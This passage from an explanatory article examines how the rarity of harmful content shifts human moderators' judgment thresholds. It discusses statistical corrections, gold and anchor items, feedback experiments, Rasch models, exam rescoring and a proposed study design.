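Here p is the probability a person gave and f is the corrected probability. The formula takes the logarithm of the odds for p, multiplies it by α and adds β. An α above 1 pushes answers away from 50%, and a positive β moves all of them towards "blast". The researchers fitted α and β to the true labels of the gold items, then applied the formula to the rest of the queue.

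For example, if α = 3 and β = 2.8, an answer of 36% has odds of 0.36/0.64, whose logarithm is −0.575. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07, which corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The same calculation changes an answer of 10% to about 2%.

Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's answers separately, which made individual misses much worse. They then averaged nine corrected answers per image and applied a second correction to the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the gold items were blasts:

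| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Majority vote of nine people | 28% | below 3% |
| Average of nine corrected people | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Epping and colleagues say that correcting individuals can be unstable and can overcorrect. Instability is a real concern, because someone who judged the minimum of 200 images saw only about 13 gold blasts. But the rise in misses is roughly what a successful correction should produce. The uncorrected error rates imply a d' of about 1.47. At a prevalence of 20%, the threshold that minimises total mistakes is then c = ln(4)/1.47, or 0.94, which means missing 58% of the blasts and wrongly flagging 5% of the normal cells. When targets are this rare and hard to recognise, even the most accurate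 threshold misses most of them. The correction did make individuals more accurate, cutting total mistakes in 1,000 images from about 175 to about 140, although misses rose from 75 to 116.

The second correction was necessary because nine people together have more information than any one of them. Someone who gives an image a 36% chance of being a blast, in a queue where 20% are blasts, has seen evidence that favours "blast" by about 2.25 to 1. If three people each gave that answer from independent evidence, the combined probability would be 74%, but the average of their answers would still be 36%. In one of the pooled datasets, about three-quarters of the images with an average answer between 29% and 43% were blasts.

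For yes-or-no labels, the second correction has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. With α = 3 and β = 2.8, a corrected average is above 50% whenever the uncorrected average is above 28%. A simpler remedy might therefore be to keep yes-or-no answers and require fewer votes, perhaps three of nine instead of five. Epping and colleagues did not test this. They also never corrected the pooled answers without first correcting the individual answers, so it is unclear whether the first correction helped.

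The correction also depends on the share of gold items that are harmful. If half of them are, a corrected probability of 75% is right for a queue that is half harmful. In a queue with 20% harmful items, the odds of harm are a quarter as high, and the right probability is 43%. A platform can adjust for this by subtracting ln(4) from β, but only if it knows the prevalence in the queue, which is often what it is trying to measure. For a related reason, Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of gold items. The platform uses one set, which matches the queue, to measure performance, and chooses the mix of the other to influence raters.

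For harassment, unlike for blood cells, a gold item's label is only a policy expert's judgment. Correcting raters against it moves them towards that expert's threshold, which is useful if the expert applies the policy faithfully. If the expert's threshold has drifted too, the correction will pass the drift on to the raters, and their measured errors will still look small.

### Classifiers trained on the labels

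Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each set of pooled labels and tested them against the true labels of images held back from training. The classifiers mostly repeated the pattern in their training labels. Those trained on labels from people given balanced gold items had more even error rates. Among the classifiers trained on labels from people shown 20% blasts, those using the twice-corrected labels had the fewest misses.

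Majority-vote labels missed 28% of the blasts, while classifiers trained on them missed 24%, so in this case training slightly reduced the bias. But every type of classifier gave less trustworthy probabilities than the labels it had learned from. A platform that removes posts above a certain predicted probability would therefore need to check the classifier's probabilities as well as the raters'. The images came from only 300 different cells, some rotated to make extra copies, so these results may not hold for text, where an insult can take far more forms.

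### Short bursts of common targets

A platform could give raters an occasional batch in which harm is common and the right answers follow immediately, instead of changing the gold items all day. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried this with simulated luggage in 2007. People searched bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. At intervals they got a burst of bags with feedback, in which weapons were common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), this was the only one of the team's remedies that made people find more rare targets; working in pairs and answering more slowly, for instance, did not help. The bursts also caused more false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the threshold.

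Professionals responded in a similar way. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners judged five sets of bags, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. The screeners detected the objects better in that set and were still doing better in the fifth, when the objects were rare again. Because the set with more banned objects came fourth, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

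*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared a burst of known items with the same number scattered through the task. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and the T was present on 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Some students also got a burst of 50 trials halfway through, half of which contained a T. Others got 50 extra trials at random points, all with a T. Both groups found more of the rare targets, with no reliable difference between them. Scattered items suit a review queue better because they can double as gold items and do not take raters away from their work.

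In a second experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. The more often a letter appeared in those trials, the more they helped people find it. A letter that never appeared in them became no easier to find, even though people searched the displays for longer. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain these results. The luggage experiments had produced a similar result, in that making a harmless target such as a water bottle common did not help people find rare guns.

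If the same is true of harm, a burst of slurs will do little to help raters catch rarer kinds of violation, at least in long transcripts they have to search. Becker and colleagues saw almost no false alarms in their main experiments, but people rarely mistake an L for a T. The luggage experiment is a better guide to borderline messages, and there the extra detections came with extra false alarms.

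Airports in many countries already use a similar system, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to the scans of real bags and tells officers immediately after they detect one. Research that Becker and colleagues cite found that detection improved at airports with the system compared with those without it, and officers said it made the job more engaging. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted items did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

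### Telling people that they miss too much

A platform could also change the feedback raters get on their mistakes without changing the items. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, started from the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. The researchers therefore told participants that they had missed a target on a fifth of the displays that had none. Participants found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms.

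In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota used summary scores instead. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. After each block, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people miss 20%, regardless of how they had actually performed. They missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but made more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not reliably change. A third group, who read that they were doing better than average, performed like the group without feedback.

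Caruso and colleagues describe the result as an overshoot, in which people became so ready to report a cancer that they reversed the usual effect of low prevalence. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because nobody in the experiment searched mammograms at a higher prevalence. But the extra reports have a clear downside. With 480 healthy images and 20 cancers, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point means recalling about five more healthy women, while lowering the miss rate by one point finds an average of 0.2 more cancers.

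In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling people that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms rose, and misses did not reliably fall. Such a message seems hard to act on, because moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

False scores have other drawbacks for an employer. Participants who read that they were doing badly reported less effort and motivation than those who read that they were doing well. Raters who discovered the deception would also have good reason to ignore later feedback, even if it was honest. Giving raters honest feedback only about their misses is safer but may not be enough. When Song and Wolfe told drivers only about hazards they had actually missed, the drivers still had a higher threshold when hazards were rare.

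Explaining why misses matter may be a better option. In the last of their five experiments, Kunar and colleagues had 20 people read an emotive text about the danger of wrong diagnoses and 20 read a neutral one. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no detected difference in false alarms. A modest rise in false alarms could easily have gone unnoticed in groups this small, especially as the first group's threshold for reporting a cancer was lower.

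Bonuses can also help, depending on what they reward. The dots experiment paid a bonus for consistency. In Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent's *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people instead earned more for finding rare targets than common ones, which reduced the effect of low prevalence. A platform that paid raters extra for each rare violation would also need to penalise false alarms, because raters could otherwise earn more by flagging everything.

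### Keeping the mix fixed

Bursts with feedback and exaggerated reports of misses lower the threshold, so if a rater's threshold has already fallen because harm became rare, they would lower it further. Keeping the share of harmful items constant is a more direct remedy for that rater, since the threshold stayed steady in the original experiments when the share of blue dots was constant. A platform could do this by adding old harmful messages whenever a filter removes new ones.

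If N new messages have a harmful share of q, and the platform wants a share of s, it needs to add

N(s − q) / (1 − s)

known harmful messages. For 1,000 new messages of which 2% are harmful, this gives:

| Harmful share the platform maintains | Messages added | Harmful messages the rater reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (nothing added) | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 89 | 109 |
| 20% | 225 | 245 |
| 50% | 960 | 980 |

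Keeping the harmful share at 10% means reading only about 9% more messages, but more than five times as much harmful material. Keeping it at 50% would nearly double the number of messages to read. The platform would also have to estimate the harmful share among the new messages, probably with a classifier, and add messages as severe as those the filter removed. If the filter removes violent threats and the platform adds mild insults, the harmful share will be the same, but the insults may now look like the worst thing in the queue.

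A fixed mix keeps the threshold steady, but not necessarily at the best level for the new messages. Raters used to a 10% share of harmful messages will wrongly flag more harmless ones than they would if they adapted perfectly to a 2% share. These extra errors are worth accepting when measuring change over time, because a steady error rate is much easier to correct than one that changes.

When the aim is only to compare two sets of items, a platform can mix them in one queue without adding other items. For example, a red team comparing an old model with a new one can shuffle the models' responses into a single batch and hide which model wrote each one. The scorers' threshold for calling a response harmful may not be ideal for either model, but it will be the same for both.

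Adding a few extreme messages, instead of many ordinary harmful ones, also keeps the range of severity wide. This worked for Levari in 2022, but it can make raters too lenient if they judge mainly by an item's position in the range, as the range-frequency example showed. It also exposes raters to the worst material a platform has.

### Asking for a comparison

A rater who chooses the worse of two messages doesn't need a threshold, and a shift in judgment that affects both messages equally doesn't change the choice. The closest experimental evidence again comes from visual search. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the effect of low prevalence.

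Somebody still has to decide whether the chosen item is a target. Becker and colleagues point out that an airport using this method would pick out an object in every bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was the target, the effect returned. A platform can therefore use comparisons to find the worst messages, but not to decide where in the ranking harm begins.

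Comparisons are also slow. Ranking 1,000 messages completely takes at least 8,500 comparisons, while judging each message separately takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A faster version would have reviewers compare each message with one fixed example that is exactly on the policy's boundary. If everything looks worse when harm is rare, the example should look worse too, and the answer should stay the same. No study seems to have tried this with harmful text, and it would need a separate example for each kind of harm, because it's hard to say whether a veiled threat is worse than a slur.

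### The cost to raters

The blood cells and letters used in these experiments are not distressing, so the results don't measure how extra exposure affects people who read abuse for a living. In a design like that of Epping and colleagues, a rater who judges 1,000 unlabelled messages also sees 500 gold items. Balancing the gold items between harmful and harmless raises the total number of harmful messages the rater sees from 300 to 450. This increase is trivial for a rater of spam but may be unacceptable for someone who reviews videos of violence.

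Milder gold items would harm raters less, but the experiments with the T and the O suggest that planted items help people find only targets similar to the planted ones. Gold items may therefore have to include graphic threats if raters need to recognise them. The extra exposure could also make gold items less effective, if Soral and colleagues are right that reading hate speech makes people less sensitive to it.

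Some remedies require no extra exposure to harmful content. A dashboard can show raters the exact prevalence, managers can explain why misses matter, and statisticians can correct pooled answers afterwards. Among people in the blood-cell experiment whose gold items matched the queue, this correction also gave the best result. A platform that handles distressing material should probably try these remedies first.

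### Which way to push

The right remedy depends on which way the threshold has moved, because adding harmful items can raise or lower it. People who saw more melanomas and received feedback became more willing to report one, while people who saw more blue dots without feedback became less willing to call a dot blue. A platform that adds known violations to a queue therefore needs to decide whether to reveal the answers. Visual search may be an exception, because Becker and colleagues found that extra targets helped people find similar ones even without feedback.

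| Change | Likely effect on the threshold | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful gold items, with immediate feedback | Falls | Blood cells, skin lesions |
| Exaggerated reports of misses | Falls, perhaps too far | Mammograms |
| Stressing why misses matter | Falls | Mammograms |
| Gold items as rarely harmful as the queue, with immediate feedback | Rises | Skin lesions, blood cells |
| Exact prevalence on a dashboard | Rises | Blood cells |
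| More harmful items, without feedback | Rises | Coloured dots |
| Same mix throughout | Stays the same | Coloured dots |

A remedy can add errors if it moves the raters' threshold further in the direction it has already shifted. On the earlier platform, 2% of 10,000 posts are harmful. Suppose the threshold has fallen, so that raters catch 97% of the harmful posts and wrongly flag 8% of the others. If a manager who is worried about missed threats introduces balanced gold items, and these lower the threshold by another 0.4 standard deviations, the raters will catch about 4 more harmful posts but wrongly flag about 760 more harmless ones. If the threshold had instead risen, so that raters caught 78% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, a remedy that raised it by another 0.4 standard deviations would increase the number of missed harmful posts from 44 to 71.

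Correcting pooled answers and keeping the mix fixed are safer when a platform doesn't know which way its raters have moved. The gold items determine the direction of the correction, so β is positive if raters flag too little and negative if they flag too much. Keeping the mix fixed avoids causing a shift in the threshold, but it will not undo one that has already happened.

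## Using repeated items to detect and correct a shift

A platform can find out which way its raters' threshold has moved by showing them some of the same messages again months later. These anchor items don't need a correct label, unlike the gold items that Epping and colleagues used for recalibration, because the platform only checks whether raters' answers have changed.

Most anchor items should be borderline. If the threshold falls enough to raise the flag rate for a borderline message from 50% to 66%, the rate for a clear violation rises only from 99% to 99.7%, which a platform would struggle to detect. A few clear cases are still worth including, because raters who start to miss them have probably stopped reading carefully.

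The platform should leave anchor items unmarked, because raters may judge them more carefully if they can tell them from ordinary messages. It should also give no feedback on them, since raters would learn the answers. Anchor items should appear at a low, constant rate, perhaps one message in a hundred. A rater who judges 400 messages a day would then see 20 anchor items in a working week.

### A worked estimate

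Suppose ten raters each judge the same 20 anchor items in January and again in June, which gives 200 judgments each time. In January 60 of the answers (30%) are "harmful", and in June 90 are (45%). Statisticians often measure such a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a "harmful" answer:

shift = ln(0.45 / 0.55) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = 0.65

The shift is positive, so raters are flagging more items and their threshold has fallen. On the scale used for the research proposals, the threshold has fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations, as it did among the young adults.

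If all the judgments were independent, the standard error would depend only on the numbers of "harmful" and "harmless" answers in each month:

√(1/60 + 1/140 + 1/90 + 1/110) = 0.21

The 95% interval would then run from 0.24 to 1.06, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the 200 judgments come from only ten people and 20 messages. If one rater has become much stricter, that affects all 20 of their June answers, and if one message now looks worse, that affects all ten answers to it. Suppose individual raters' shifts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual messages' shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is then roughly

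√(0.21² + 0.8²/10 + 0.5²/20) = 0.35

The interval now runs from −0.03 to 1.33, so the platform can't rule out that nothing has changed. More anchor items for the same ten raters would not help much, because the differences between raters alone produce a standard error of 0.25. Using more raters would be better. If forty people each judged five of the 20 items, the standard error would fall to about 0.27 with the same 200 judgments.

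To convert June's labels to January's threshold, the platform subtracts 0.65 from the log-odds of a flag. It has to do this separately for messages of different severity, as in this example:

| Messages | Share of queue | Flagged in June | Adjusted to January's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 5% | 99% | 98.1% |
| Borderline | 10% | 45% | 30% |
| Clearly harmless | 85% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
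| Whole queue | 100% | 9.5% | 7.9% |

Subtracting 0.65 from the log-odds of the overall rate would give 5.2%, which would imply that the January raters would have passed many of the clear violations. Uncertainty about the shift also makes the adjusted rate uncertain, and with the wider interval, the rate for borderline messages could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. The adjustment applies only to rates, so it can't show which messages the raters flagged in June but the same raters would have passed in January.

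### Separating the message from the rater

With more data, a platform can estimate every rater's threshold at once using a Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For yes-or-no answers, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − α

Here p is the probability of a "harmful" answer, θ is how harmful the message is, and α is the rater's "severity". Confusingly, research on hate speech calls a rater severe if they have a high threshold and so flag less. If θ is 1, a rater with a severity of 1.85 flags the message 30% of the time, and one with a severity of 1.20 flags it 45% of the time.

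*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied a fuller version to hate speech. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, and the model also estimated how much hatefulness each question and each answer option required. The resulting dataset has 11,143 raters and 50,070 comments, according to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). Most raters read different comments, but more than 200 people rated each of 70 reference comments, which were the basis for a common scale.

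To study change over time, researchers estimate a separate severity for each rater in each period. This works only if some messages, called anchor items, appear in both periods. If every message in June were worse by 0.65 and every rater's severity were also higher by 0.65, the answers would be the same as in January, and researchers could not detect either change from them. Anchor items solve this because their θ stays fixed.

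*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) described Rasch procedures for detecting several kinds of change in raters, including effects of practice or fatigue and changes in how often a rater uses the ends of the scale, and tested them on simulated data. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) looked for changes in accuracy and use of the scale among people who graded Advanced Placement essays in 2002.

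Some newer models assume that a rater's severity in one period is close to their severity in the previous period. This assumption improves estimates when each rater judges few items per period and severity changes gradually. It is less suitable for a platform that has just installed a new filter, because it could make a sudden shift look smaller and slower than it was.

### When only some kinds of message move

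A single correction works only if the threshold has moved equally for all kinds of message. Suppose half of the anchor judgments concern insults and half concern medical misinformation. Raters flagged 30% of both in January. In June they flag 60% of the insults and still 30% of the misinformation, so the average is again 45% and the estimated shift is again 0.65. Subtracting this shift from both gives 44% for insults and 18% for misinformation, when both should be 30%. The insult rate is still too high, and the misinformation rate, which needed no correction, is now too low.

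A Rasch model can detect this with an extra term for each combination of rater and question, or of rater and type of message. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models, using the scale based on human ratings. All nine had a lower threshold for hatefulness than the median human rater. But their thresholds for saying that a comment dehumanized people, or called for violence or genocide, were generally higher than their overall severity implied. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what a single severity per model would predict. All nine models also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity implied, while most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

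These are differences between raters, not changes over time, but they show that a single number can describe a rater poorly. A rater's threshold also depends on which group a post targets. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), 857 Americans labeled 56 posts about eight groups. The posts were chosen because experts had disagreed about them. The researchers used Rasch models to estimate each person's tendency to see hate speech against each group, and found that it was slightly stronger for groups the person considered competent. Each estimate was based on only seven posts, so individual estimates are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that a platform's anchor items should cover different targets as well as different rules.

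### Rescoring old exam answers

Educational testing has a similar problem. If this year's students get higher essay marks than last year's, they may write better, or the scorers may have become more lenient. Testing agencies therefore have current scorers mark some old answers again.

NCES, the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, has scorers for the national assessment of students mark answers from an earlier assessment. In 2020, scorers marked reading answers that nine-year-olds had written for the 2012 assessment, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. NCES expects agreement between years to be about as high as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. For a complex writing question with a six-point scale, it considers 60% agreement acceptable. A platform needs a similar baseline for agreement between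 raters, because different raters label borderline messages differently even when no threshold has moved.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, tested what happens without rescoring on a licensing exam for educators in which written answers made up 30% of the total score. New scorers marked the answers of about 500 earlier candidates, mixed in with new ones. Converting scores between the two administrations with the original marks produced a large error compared with using the new marks. Having one person rescore each answer instead of two gave similar results, although scores came out somewhat too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. A platform could probably save money by using one rescorer too. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a similar adjustment to a state's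 reading and writing scores.

The drift can also be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that shifts in severity and leniency changed students' scores by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. The company sells test scoring, so it has an interest in this result. A student's total also combines many marks, and shifts can partly cancel because some marks became stricter and others more lenient. This doesn't happen when a moderator makes a single decision about a message.

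Choosing which old items to repeat based on their earlier flags can create the appearance of a shift. Suppose raters have a 30% chance of flagging each message in a borderline set, in both January and June. The platform picks 100 messages that raters flagged in January and 100 that they passed, so the January rate in its sample is 50%. In June, raters flag about 30 of each hundred. The rate appears to have dropped to 30%, although the raters haven't changed, because the platform chose the messages by their January flags, which were partly due to chance.

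*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) simulated this problem for exam answers. When the sample contained equal numbers from each old score, the usual test reported drift far too often. The paper's remedy requires a second score from the first occasion. In the example, a second group of raters would judge the same messages in January. That group would flag about 30 of the 100 messages that the first group had flagged, the same number as in June, so the platform would correctly conclude that the threshold had not moved. In the simulations, this kind of comparison falsely indicated drift only about 2% of the time. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that rates of agreement can be misleading for the same reason. A platform can also avoid the problem by choosing its anchor items before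 collecting fresh January judgments of them.

### Old and new models in one blind batch

Mixing an old and a new model's responses in one blind batch gives a fair comparison between them. If the batch also includes old responses that the same raters have scored before, the change in those scores shows whether their threshold for harm has moved.

In the earlier example, scorers counted 20 of the old model's 60 borderline responses as successful attacks. If they now count 30, the estimated shift is 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.38 even if the judgments are independent. This estimate is too uncertain to use for correcting old reports. The comparison between the models is still fair, because it doesn't depend on the estimate of the shift.

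Teams that release many versions should keep some of the first model's responses in every batch. If they link each version only to the one before, the errors accumulate, so four links with a standard error of 0.21 each give a total standard error of 0.42. Blinding can also fail, because a scorer who has read hundreds of responses may recognise a model from the way it refuses and expect the newer one to be safer.

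### A small example of hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. The uses came in two mixed batches, and in each batch 40 early items appeared again later as hidden repeats.

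One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. These changes are not evidence of a shift, but the test is weak because both annotators found few uses annoying and most of the repeats were probably not borderline.

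The repeats also could not explain the largest change, which was between two batches labelled on different days. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Each item was repeated only within its own batch, so the repeats can't show whether the annotator's threshold had moved or the second batch was more annoying. To distinguish the two, a platform has to include the same anchor items in both of the periods it wants to compare.

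To guard against the shift that Levari and colleagues had found, the researchers kept some uses from 2019 papers in the second batch. These uses rarely annoyed anyone. The researchers also warn against comparing rates between sets. The first annotator found 12% of one OpenAI model's uses annoying in one mixed set and 20% in a later one. The difference could be due to chance, since the two sets contained different sentences, or to a change in the annotator.

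### What can go wrong with anchor items

Raters may remember an anchor item and repeat their earlier answer, which would make their threshold look steadier than it is. A platform can reduce this by waiting several months before repeating an item and drawing from a large pool, so that no rater sees the same item often. Memorable messages and messages that mention an old news event make poor anchor items because raters can tell that they are repeats.

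A change in policy can also affect raters' answers. If a new rule bans a certain insult in April, raters should flag it more in June. The platform should exclude anchor items that the rule affects, which requires a record of every change to the guidelines and the procedure. NCES keeps such a record for each exam question and reviews it before the next round of scoring. Even so, agreement between scorers on its writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, which NCES attributes mainly to changes in policies and procedures. Scorers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups in 2002, but they all worked alone in 2007.

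The meaning of a message can change while its words stay the same, for example when an innocent phrase becomes a code for a slur. A comparison group whose queue stays the same helps separate such changes from the effect of the queue. If ratings of repeated items shift by 0.65 among raters whose queue has changed and by 0.25 in the comparison group, the change in the queue probably accounts for only 0.40. The rest could come from the news, fatigue or a broader idea of harm in society. The platform should assign raters to the two groups at random, since otherwise the stricter raters might end up in one group.

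If the most lenient raters leave in March, the team will flag more in June even if the remaining raters' standards haven't changed. To find out whether prevalence affects people's judgment, the platform should compare only the raters who worked in both January and June. To adjust its published figures, it should compare the whole January team with the whole June team, as testing agencies do.

Too many anchor items would change the mix of messages. In a queue where 2% of messages are harmful, a rater flags about two clear violations per hundred messages. If a tenth of the queue were anchor items, the rater would flag another three or four per hundred, which could hide the scarcity the platform is trying to study. With one anchor item per hundred messages, the rater would flag fewer than one extra message per two hundred.

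### An experiment that would test the competing views

A platform can use anchor items to detect a shift in its own raters' judgments. To find out how prevalence affects harm raters in general, researchers would need to control which messages the raters see. They could recruit working moderators, or train people to a similar level, and have them apply a real platform's policy to three sets of 400 messages.

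In the first set, 20% of the messages would be harmful for all three groups. In the second set, that share would fall to 2% for one group, stay at 20% for another and rise to 50% for the other. In the third set, it would return to 20%. A tenth of the messages in every set would be borderline test items, the same ones for all groups. The 120 test items would rotate so that each appeared equally often in all three sets and nobody read one twice.

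Half of each group would learn the right answer after each ordinary message in the first two sets, but never after a test item. Some of the ordinary messages would have to be hard, because people who make no mistakes learn little from feedback. Nobody would get feedback in the third set. The researchers would not tell participants how common harmful messages were, since people who know the rate may behave as if they had feedback.

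At ten seconds per message, the task would take each person a little over three hours. If individual shifts vary as much as in the worked estimate, 40 people in each of the six cells would give almost a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.65 compared with the steady group.

The table shows how often raters should flag the test items in the second set, compared with the first, according to each view:

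| Harmful share | Feedback | Concept change | Low-prevalence effect | Feedback decides | Policy and training prevent a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No | More | Less | More | Same |
| Falls | Yes | More | Less | Less | Same |
| Stays the same | No | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Stays the same | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rises | No | Less | More | Less | Same |
| Rises | Yes | Less | More | More | Same |

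The "concept change" and "low-prevalence effect" columns show simple versions of these views, in which feedback doesn't affect the direction of the shift. Few researchers would now defend the simple concept-change view for raters who get feedback, because Levari himself worked on the experiments that found the opposite.

The third set would test whether the shift lasts. If raters flagged more test items when harm became rare because of a comparison effect, the increase should wear off during the third set. If their concept of harm changed, they should keep flagging more than the steady group until the end. Raters who flagged less because of feedback should continue to do so if they resemble the people who judged blood cells and skin lesions. Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect should fade as raters notice that harm is common again.
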